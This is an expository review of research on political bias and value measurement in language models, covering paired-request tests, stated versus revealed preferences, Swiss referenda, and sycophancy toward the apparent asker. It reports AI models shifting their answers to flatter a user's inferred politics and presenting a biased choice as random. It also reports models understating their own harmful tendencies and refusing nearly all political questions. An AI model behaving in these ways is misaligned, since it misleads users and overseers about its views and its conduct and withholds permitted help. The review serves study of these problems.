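Companies test their models for political bias, partly because of political pressure. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 US executive order that aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests that use free text to measure whether a model treats political views fairly.

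OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without a good reason. Worst-case scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

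The check for selective coverage can detect a nominally neutral reply that favours one side, which an engagement rate misses. But the overall score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that favours the left and one that equally favours the right could both score 0.1, so the score can't be used to predict which way users would drift.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 500 concerned a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would be 5% of the political ones.

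Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired requests from opposing perspectives, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, checking whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. The scores for equal treatment were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, so small differences between companies mean little.

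To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs. The two graders agreed on equal treatment 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The three judges in PoliticsBench agreed closely, but all of them placed a balanced reply left of centre. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the replies sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked.

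A paired test is good at detecting a model that writes a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other, but it doesn't measure what the model writes when a user requests no side. In IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini's responses were mostly favourable on 167 of the 212 issues when prompts asked for support, and mostly unfavourable on 197 when they asked for opposition, so it must have argued both sides on at least 152. With neutral prompts, it leaned one way on 111 issues. There must therefore be at least 51 issues on which it argued either side on request but favoured one by default.

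Anthropic's test is also limited to single replies and mainly to US politics. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores are out of date, but a test for drift could still use their methods. The paired requests could show whether a model helps one side more, and OpenAI's separate bias scores could identify apparently neutral replies that need a closer look.

### Why free text differs from survey answers

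The simplest reason a model's stance in free text can differ from its forced-choice answer is that free text leaves room to hedge. A model that must choose between "agree" and "disagree" gives the same answer whether it favours one side slightly or strongly. In an essay, it can spend nine paragraphs on one side and one on the other, or give each side five. This is why most of GPT-4o-mini's free-text responses on an issue can be neutral even when it gives a definite answer in forced choice.

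Each kind of writing also has its own conventions. Opinion columns usually argue for something, encyclopedia entries balance viewpoints, and advice to someone in distress often begins with sympathy. A model that follows these conventions will express different stances in different tasks, even when the question is otherwise the same. This may also contribute to the reversals between multiple choice and free text in the 2024 Political Compass experiments.

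In free text, the model also chooses which considerations to mention, while a survey answer contains only its conclusion. Nair and Wang found an example in a reply by Qwen2 7B about confronting a friend. The model generally ranked respect and trust above avoiding conflict, and when it presented the argument for avoiding conflict, it added that letting the matter go could erode respect and trust. The reply gave both sides but rebutted only one. A survey would miss this, as would a classifier that only checked whether the reply mentioned both sides.

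Free text would reveal what a model "really" thinks only if the model had a single underlying stance that essays show more accurately than ratings do. The evidence for such a stance is mixed. Huang's free-text decisions correlated strongly with balanced ratings, which suggests that both formats measured something shared. Nair and Wang's weak correlations suggest the opposite, though they come from much smaller models and noisier methods. If a single stance exists, a position estimated from several formats should predict the model's answers in a format not yet used. When that prediction fails, calling one format the true one adds no information about the model.

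A test for drift can leave this question open, because users can respond only to the text they read. Free text has an advantage for such a test if the requests that produce it resemble the users' own. IssueBench's essay requests resemble those of people who use a chatbot to write about politics, while van Nuenen's posts are closer to what people write when they bring it their personal problems. Someone who asks for a campaign speech may also be less influenced by its arguments than someone who asks what to do about a brother's tuition is by the advice, even if a classifier gives both replies the same label.

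## General principles compared with concrete choices

A language model may rank honesty above kindness when asked a general question, then help a user write a comforting lie to a dying grandfather. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. A model's stated preferences are the values it endorses in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the values implied by its choices in concrete cases. This matters for a test of drift because people who bring a chatbot their problems mostly read its answers to particular cases, while the statements they rate before and after using it are often general.

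Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, proposed a simple measure of the gap. If two principles compete, and Pr(a) is how often a model favours principle a in answer to a general question, the deviation is

D = |Pr(a | context) − Pr(a)|.

Researchers asked, for example, whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They then put the model in control of a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into one or two other people. A model that accepts the sacrifice in 90% of its general answers but swerves in 40% of the driving cases has a deviation of 0.5. The average deviation across all questions was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

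A model can answer the general and concrete questions differently without being inconsistent. It could, on principle, accept killing one person to save five but reject killing two, because killing two is a worse trade. Another general question was whether people put looks above money when they choose partners. This is about how people behave, so a model can answer "no" and still choose the better-looking partner when told to play Peter, who earns $80,000.

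Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a choice in an imaginary dilemma doesn't reveal a preference, because the choice has no consequences. In their experiments, models had to carry out the task they picked. When given two questions and told to answer one, all 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements, so engagement may be low on the items in a moral test. The objection matters less here, because a model's advice can influence users whether or not the model has anything at stake.

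### How choices become a ranking

Researchers compare principles with choices across many values by using each set of answers to rank the values. For general questions, they ask the model to choose between every pair of values and count how often each value wins. For dilemmas, as in Nair and Wang's study, each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected action.

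Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the two rankings agree. With n values and a difference in rank of d for each,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here is a made-up example with five values.

| Value | General questions won | Rank | Dilemmas won | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 4 of 4 | 1 | 62% | 2 | 1 |
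| Care | 3 of 4 | 2 | 55% | 3 | 1 |
| Freedom | 2 of 4 | 3 | 43% | 4 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 of 4 | 4 | 70% | 1 | 9 |
| Creativity | 0 of 4 | 5 | 20% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The whole drop from 1 to 0.4 comes from privacy, because the other four values are in the same order in both rankings.

Win rates are fair only if every value faces similar opponents, which a set of dilemmas doesn't guarantee. Many researchers therefore use Elo ratings, a system designed for chess in which beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points. A value rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 600 points above is expected to win about 97%.

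### Sixteen values in risky situations

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used this method on 16 values drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Their dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, puts the model in the role of an AI system facing a hard decision. In one dilemma, it discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing the fraud would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten thousand dilemmas and label the values behind each action, then used 3,000 of them. To get the stated ranking, they asked 1,200 general questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold.

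The stated and revealed rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th in general questions and first in the dilemmas.

These figures are consistent with no relationship between the models' general answers and their choices. With only 16 values, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be at least 0.318 away from zero about 23% of the time, so the figures don't show that the models did the opposite of what they endorsed. Privacy alone contributed about a fifth of the total squared difference in each model. The results still count against using the general answers to predict the choices.

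The results also don't show that privacy is these models' top value in ordinary conversation. Chiu and colleagues wrote the dilemmas to expose seven risky behaviours, including privacy violation. Privacy may have won so often because the alternative was something developers train models not to do. Values also win and lose in groups, so a value that often appears beside a strong one will win more often than it might alone. Finally, a model deciding what it should do as an AI system is in a different position from one advising a user about a sister's diary.

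The revealed rankings were at least more stable than the stated ones. Chiu and colleagues compared the revealed rankings across five settings, such as healthcare and education, and the stated rankings across five ways of wording the question. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude's revealed rankings scored 0.76 and its stated ones 0.55. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.69 and 0.63.

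### What happens when a model can decline to choose

Chiu and colleagues made the models choose every time. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) repeated the comparison on 24 models but also let them answer "equal" or "it depends". It calculated its rankings without these neutral answers.

When models had to give non-neutral answers to both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two sets of answers varied widely across models. When the researchers allowed neutral answers only to the general questions, the correlation rose in most models, including from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

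The rise is easy to explain if many of the forced answers were nearly random. Sixteen values make 120 pairs. Suppose a model has a strong preference in 50 of them and no settled preference in the other 70. When it is forced to choose, option order or wording decides those 70 answers, and they count as much towards the ranking as the 50 strong ones. When the model can decline, most of those 70 answers disappear. Mahajan and colleagues found that models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general questions, so there was a lot of noise to remove.

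Dropping the answers that take no side also makes the test easier to pass. The higher correlation shows that choices tend to follow principles where the model has a clear principle, but not what happens on the other pairs. Dropping answers can also distort win rates. If a model takes a side on privacy only when the alternative is creativity, and always prefers privacy, then privacy's win rate is 100%, even though that rate covers only one easy comparison.

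The fall has a similar cause, but this time the discarded answers include most of the evidence. Some small Mistral models answered neutrally in nearly all the dilemmas. If a model takes a side in 5% of 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values is based on 150 choices. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and both rankings have a reliability of 0.9. The formula for noisy scores, used earlier for short and long answers, then gives an observed correlation of about 0.72. If the reliability of the dilemma ranking falls to 0.1, the observed correlation drops to 0.24, even though the model's preferences haven't changed. With reliability that low, some models will have negative correlations by chance. The few dilemmas that still get a definite answer may also be unusual.

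The last set-up is the most realistic of the three for a test of drift, since few users forbid a chatbot to answer "it depends". A model that nearly always gives that answer has a low engagement rate, and the near-zero correlation is not evidence that its principles conflict with its conduct.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking of values by putting that ranking in the system prompt, with an instruction always to follow the higher value. This didn't reliably help, and it made the Claude models' choices agree less with their rankings. A strict order of 16 values is a crude guide to a real dilemma, so the result may reflect the instruction as much as the models.

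### A political survey and 48 referenda

Value rankings are more abstract than the questions voters argue about. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared two sets of political questions that Swiss citizens and politicians had answered themselves.

The first was Smartvote, a 75-question survey that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Models answered "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", which Barmettler scored as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Eight questions about dividing up a budget didn't fit this scale, leaving 67. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, using

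agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²).

The second was a set of 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine flagship models read text from the official voting booklets and answered "yes" or "no". In the main version, which used short German summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so the analysis covers the other eight models. Agreement here is the share of votes on which a model's answer matched a party's official recommendation.

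On the survey, the models generally agreed most with the two left-wing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Many departed somewhat from this, usually by agreeing most with the more centrist Green Liberals. On the referenda, most of the eight flagship models agreed most with the Centre party. On average, they were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre on the survey, but 22 points closer to the Centre on the referenda.

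Barmettler also ordered the six main parties from left to right and correlated that order with how much each model agreed with each party. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily towards the right. The average for the eight models was −0.77 on the survey and +0.34 on the referenda. A model's position on the survey didn't predict whether it would vote more with the left or the right on the referenda (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55).

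Barmettler describes the survey as abstract and the referenda as concrete, and suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has visible downsides. The contrast is less sharp than this, because one survey question asks about a specific policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The survey prompts also included arguments for and against, while the summaries in the main referendum test did not, so something other than abstraction could have caused the shift.

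### Could something else explain the Swiss result?

The change of answer scale is one possible explanation. A model that answers "rather yes" when a party answers "rather no" still gets 75% agreement on the survey, but the same disagreement in a yes/no vote counts as zero. This lowers agreement overall. In principle it could also reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it couldn't. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to two questions. A left-wing party answers "rather no" to both, and a centre party answers "rather yes" and "no". By the survey's formula, the model agrees 75% with the left and 72% with the centre. Scored as yes or no, it agrees 0% with the left and 50% with the centre. The change of scale alone seems unlikely to have moved all eight models that far, but Barmettler accepts that the study can't fully separate its effect. Rescoring the survey answers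 as yes or no and repeating the party comparison would show how much the scale matters.

The left-to-right correlation moved in the same direction for all eight models, which is decent evidence of a shift. If either direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance once in 128 tries (p = 0.008). The evidence that survey positions don't predict votes is much weaker. With only eight models, a measured correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.55. The models' survey positions were also very close together, which left little variation that could predict votes.

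Two models voted "no" on almost every proposal. Grok 4.20 voted "yes" on 3 of the 48 and Mistral Large on 8. They rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as an aversion to change. Because left-wing parties recommend change more often, a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing even if it hasn't moved to the right on any issue. But "yes" always meant accepting the proposal in these referenda, so the votes can't distinguish an aversion to change from a bias towards the word "no", similar to the biases found in other models using balanced yes/no questions. Mistral's answers in other languages make the second explanation more likely, because an aversion to change shouldn't depend on the translation. It voted "yes" 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, although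 it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The overall shift remains when both models are excluded, since the other six also moved in the same direction.

The hardest problem is that the models' training data may have included the results. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 won with 55% or less. A short summary gives little basis for predicting results that close, so GPT-5.4 may well have learned them from news coverage.

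Memorized results could explain the shift to the centre if the model votes for the side that won. It would then agree with each party exactly as often as that party won, so it would look centrist if the centre parties won most often. Barmettler argues that memory couldn't explain the shift, because a memorized result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with, but in this case it would.

To check whether the models remembered the results, Barmettler compared votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. Each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the later figure by 12.5 points. Neither model's score was suspiciously high, so the check is weak evidence about GPT-5.4 or another model that matched 96% of the results. Excluding GPT-5.4, that other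 model, and the two that kept voting "no" leaves only four models.

The Swiss study is therefore good evidence that a model's apparent politics can change with the set of questions, though it is only weak evidence about the cause. Whatever the cause, such a change could mislead a test of drift. A researcher who took a model's position from the survey might predict that its users would move left, even though users who asked about the next referendum were getting centrist answers.

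### Value questionnaires and everyday decisions

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared answers to a 40-item value questionnaire with decisions about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each of 3,000 Reddit posts, they had two models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. They used these to make 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four actions expressing different values. Ten models answered the questions, and 47 people answered about 110 each.

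The questionnaire scores and the choices correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Rewording the prompt also changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices. The average variation across five wordings was 9.3% of the score for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the choices.

If people's answers about general principles match their concrete choices almost as poorly as the models' do, the gap isn't peculiar to language models, and part of it may come from the multiple-choice questions. The models' choices were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, and the average model's choices correlated at 0.99 with the average person's. This may be because some of the prepared actions were better advice. If the action written for "power" usually sounds ruthless, almost everyone will avoid it, whatever they think of power in general.

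These averages also hide the participants who could drift toward the models. Correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some participants made very different choices from the models.

### Can questionnaires predict what a model will do?

The argument against predicting a model's concrete choices from its stated principles starts from the rule that a score is a guide to conduct only if people have checked it against conduct, however consistent the answers are. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that models really have, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. The models' answers were highly repeatable and formed five clear scales. But when 151 people rated what the same models wrote in reply to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average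 correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves.

Moral questionnaires fail the same check. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. Models that scored higher on a moral concern should have given advice that favoured that concern more, but the correlations were weak or negative. The comparison by Song and colleagues described earlier also found poor agreement between value questionnaires and likely replies.

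The conclusion follows only if the mismatch comes from the questionnaires and not from bad measures of conduct. Contreras's results support this premise, because human raters and judge models agreed fairly well about how the models behaved (a correlation of 0.51). But the premise doesn't hold everywhere. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined the same kind of gap in people, comparing the qualities they said they wanted in AI responses with the responses they rated highly. It found almost no match when it measured those qualities by features of the text, and a positive match when it used other participants' impressions.

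If all three premises are true, a questionnaire can't replace observing what a model does. *Mind the Gap* responds to the third premise. Forced choice makes indifference look like preference, so the test itself creates some of the measured gap. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 shows that this effect can account for a large part of the gap. It can't account for all of it, because Contreras used a five-point scale, which doesn't force a model to one side, and assessed conduct from free text.

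The questions may also have been too broad. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared general personality items, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with questions about a particular task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. The model's answers to the general items did not predict its behavior. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the task-specific questions predicted behavior in three of the four tasks about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40.

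When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation, only two of 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The average correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to social pressure. They conclude that, for social pressure, the model's earlier answers had been influencing its behaviour. Users never see a researcher's questionnaire, so only the results from separate conversations apply to them.

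There is some evidence that models' stated preferences carry over to concrete choices. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much they favoured various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had favoured, usually while presenting the choice as random. This is close to the influence that a test for drift is meant to detect, although hobbies are easier to choose between than duties.

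Asking a model to predict its own conduct doesn't avoid the problem. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that such predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what the models did, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour just as well (0.28). The models also described themselves as less prone to harmful behaviour than they were.

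Jung and colleagues and Contreras tested whether questionnaires can distinguish one model from another. If 20 models all favour care over loyalty to nearly the same degree, the small differences in their scores may predict nothing, even though the questionnaire describes each model correctly. A drift test usually involves one model and needs its position on each item, so results that compare values or situations within a single model are more relevant. Those results range from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

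The argument shows that general answers need checking, but not that they are always wrong. If users will rate the statement "Honesty matters more than sparing people's feelings", a researcher can ask the model to rate it too, then collect the model's advice on a dozen cases where honesty and sparing feelings conflict. If the rating and the advice agree, the predicted direction of drift is clear. If they differ, the researcher can keep both as possible reference positions, though the advice is probably closer to what users have read.

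## Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

Researchers usually ask a model a question with no introduction, but users say more about themselves. Someone who asks whether abortion should be legal may already have mentioned their church, their daughter or how they voted. Accommodation is a shift in a model's answer toward the view it attributes to the user. Researchers often call this sycophancy, a word that also covers flattery and agreement with factual mistakes. If a model accommodates strongly, few users may ever receive the position that researchers record.

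### How preference training can produce accommodation

Raters often choose answers that agree with them, and preference training rewards the answers they choose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how agreement itself can come to raise the reward score, so that training the model to score highly makes it more likely to agree.

A small preference among raters for answers that agree with the user could have a large effect. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, then under the earlier formula, preference training with β = 0.2 raises a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 73%. This tendency to agree has no fixed political direction, because the agreeable answer depends on the user.

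Real preference data are less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. The preferred replies validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure to agree seems to be confined to some kinds of conversation, so how much a model accommodates its user probably varies by topic too.

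### The same questions from different askers

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models' accommodation of whoever seems to be asking affects the questionnaire results that place most models on the left. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 answered the Political Compass statements, as well as 25 political quiz questions and 1,540 national survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The researchers then repeated the Compass, the quiz and the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, changing only a sentence before each question. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and another said "progressive Democrat" instead. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

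For each survey question, they measured how far the model's answer was from the answers of Democrats and of Republicans. Their measure, the normalised Wasserstein distance, takes the order of the options into account:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)| / (K − 1),

where K is the number of options, F(k) and G(k) are the shares of the model's and the group's answers that fall on option k or an earlier one, and the sum runs over the options. Suppose Democrats split 60, 20, 10 and 10% across four options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and Republicans split 10, 20, 20 and 50%. A model that answers "somewhat support" is 0.30 from Democrats and 0.43 from Republicans. If it answers "somewhat oppose", the distances are 0.50 and 0.30, so one step is enough to make the model closer to Republicans.

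When the asker wasn't introduced, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions. When the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 points, to between 14% and 43%. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. These shares could exaggerate the change, because a small shift in an answer can flip which party it is closer to, but the Political Compass scores also moved a long way. On a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), five of the six models crossed the midpoint, including GPT-5, which went from −1.07 to 0.47. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

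Introducing the asker as a university researcher who studies AI changed the share by no more than five points, perhaps because the models already answered as if to someone similar. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of 353 descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. They also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, using the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models named the answer that Democrats favour 75% of the time. This rose to 87% when the asker was introduced as the progressive Democrat and fell to 19% for the conservative Republican.

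Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure accommodation to an imagined researcher who expects left-leaning answers. The 75% is weak evidence for this, because a model that treats an answer as correct may also predict that the asker wants it. The models rated the unnamed asker 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is close to the midpoint. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing homework or a retiree also changed the models' average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035 on the same 30 questions, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. These models therefore seem to give left-leaning answers to a range of people who don't present themselves as conservative.

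### An instruction, or a lack of room

The models may have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected a Democratic answer even without such a sentence. They add that models that started further left shifted more to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models committed to left-wing views should have resisted such an instruction.

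Neither reply is conclusive. The models' assumptions about an unnamed asker don't show how they interpret the Republican sentence. The correlation would also appear if that sentence made every model play the same Republican. For example, if all six ended at 0.5 on the Compass, a model that started at −1.2 would move 1.7 points, while one that started at −0.4 would move only 0.9. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested explicit ideological descriptions on seven open models. Right-authoritarian descriptions moved all seven in the intended direction, usually further than left-libertarian ones did. A similar asymmetry therefore appears when models are actually playing a character.

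The models also moved right, though less, when the introduction described the asker as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. This is better evidence of accommodation, because that introduction is hard to read as an instruction. The larger drop, of 28 to 62 points, probably combines accommodation with obedience to an apparent instruction.

Törnberg and Schimmel report that, measured by distance, the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one. This difference may reflect where the model started. If a model is already closer to Democrats on 74% of questions, that share can rise by only 26 points but can fall by 74. Taking the middle of each reported range, the progressive cue produced about 58% of the possible shift in its direction, and the conservative cue about 61%.

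Distances have a similar limit, because a single answer can't match a group whose members disagree. In the example above, no answer is closer to Democrats than 0.23. The ratio of eight also comes from dividing by a number close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs of the questions, the leftward shift in distance from Democrats disappeared. Törnberg and Schimmel note that their correlations fit the explanation that models accommodate both sides but start close to the liberal one. If so, a researcher who used the default as everyone's reference position would be roughly right about what liberal users receive and badly wrong about what conservative users receive.

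### Whom a model answers

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used conversations closer to ordinary use. A scripted user greeted the system, explained their views on a topic over several messages, and then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" The user pressed twice for a direct answer without saying which answer they wanted. On abortion, users ranged in five steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and in some conversations the user revealed no view. The objection about instructions is much weaker here because no script asked for an answer from a particular side.

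The 7,500 conversations covered six systems and five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Two judge models classified every answer and gave a score from 0 to 10 to each one that took a position. Timoneda counted answers that only described both sides as refusals, and analysed refusals as an outcome instead of discarding them. The refusal rate is one minus the engagement rate. The table shows the results for abortion, where 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

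| System | Refusal rate | Lowest and highest average position across kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none |

GPT answered nearly everyone and moved toward each user's side, though its answers to strongly conservative users were moderate on average. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok refused most of the time and leaned toward the user's side when they did answer. Grok did so unevenly, giving conservative answers to conservative users but moderate answers to strongly liberal ones. The models' behavior also varied by topic. On Catalan independence,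 Claude refused nearly everyone, while DeepSeek answered most users.

The figures for systems that seldom answered are less reliable, because the few answers they gave may differ from the ones they would have given to the questions they refused. When Timoneda scored every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the result, only GPT's accommodation on abortion remained. This test is very severe, but it shows how much the other estimates depend on a minority of replies.

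A system can also influence a user before it refuses to answer a direct question. Timoneda had the judges score the replies to the user's opening statements about abortion. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, although DeepSeek later refused most direct questions. Gemma's replies to strongly liberal users reached 7.03 before returning to the middle. A researcher who scored only the answers to direct questions would miss these positions.

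All six systems accommodated users on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint on abortion. Timoneda treats this restraint as a policy that developers control, though the experiment can't show which behaviour they intended. Every system condemned Nazism to every user. On climate change, four systems gave nearly the same answer to everyone, Gemma refused to answer skeptics about half the time, and Grok's average fell from 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing to 6.78 for strong skeptics.

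In the abortion conversations, the user also asked about gun control, which they had not mentioned before. Only Grok's answers about guns varied with the user's views on abortion. It replied "Yes" to free access to guns in 35% of its answers to strongly anti-abortion users, and never to users who favoured legal abortion. The gun question came right after the system had guessed the user's politics, which may have made the effect stronger than in ordinary use.

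### A change between releases

Timoneda collected the same abortion conversations from Grok 3 in February 2026 and compared them with Grok 4.3's from July. With refusals scored as 5, the average position was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, but the answers behind these averages were very different. When Grok 3 took a position, it averaged 9.24 for strongly liberal users and 1.90 for moderately conservative ones, so it accommodated both sides. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.41 for strongly liberal users and 0.83 for strongly conservative ones. It also answered moderately conservative users 33% of the time, up from 13% for Grok 3.

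The average stayed flat mainly because it included the refusals. Grok 3 took a position in 100 of 750 answers and Grok 4.3 in 150, so at least 80% of the scores in each average were fives given to answers that took no position. Among the answers that did take a position, the average fell from 5.74 to 3.58. Some groups were small (Grok 3 gave strongly conservative users only two such answers), and a single model scored the answers. Still, a liberal user who stayed with Grok from February to July could have gone from getting agreement to getting a moderate reply. This is one reason to freeze the model version during a test for drift.

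### Labels, opinions and loaded words

A model can respond to a user's group but not their opinion, or the reverse. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas, each with an invented news item that gave evidence for both sides. They added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion that didn't reveal a group, both, or neither. Three judge models scored the replies from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

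All 13 models moved toward the view they associated with the user's group. A model's score for each cue, either a group label or a stated opinion, was its rightward shift minus its leftward shift. Kimi K2.5 scored 15.8 for labels but −5.2 for opinions, so it moved against what users said. Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.6 for labels and 10.3 for opinions. Models that scored higher for labels tended to score lower for opinions (rank correlation −0.76), so a test that used only stated opinions could rate a model as robust when a label would easily move it. When both cues were present, the shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts.

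The label was in the system prompt and the opinion was in the user's message. Fu and colleagues swapped the positions for two models, and both effects remained. Replies to a label alone looked more balanced than replies to an opinion. The judges found that 30% of replies to a label treated one side as the only defensible one, compared with 38% for an opinion and 18% with neither cue. A user would therefore have more trouble noticing accommodation to a label than to an opinion.

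Vocabulary can also reveal a user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* compared questions about "undocumented migrants" with the same questions about "illegal immigrants", and did the same with paired terms on other topics. Changing the term reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed ones. These effects differ from those of neutral paraphrases because a loaded term characterizes its subject as well as hinting at who is speaking. A biography that states the user's ideology gives a cleaner measure of accommodation. With such biographies, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives on a five-point scale ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

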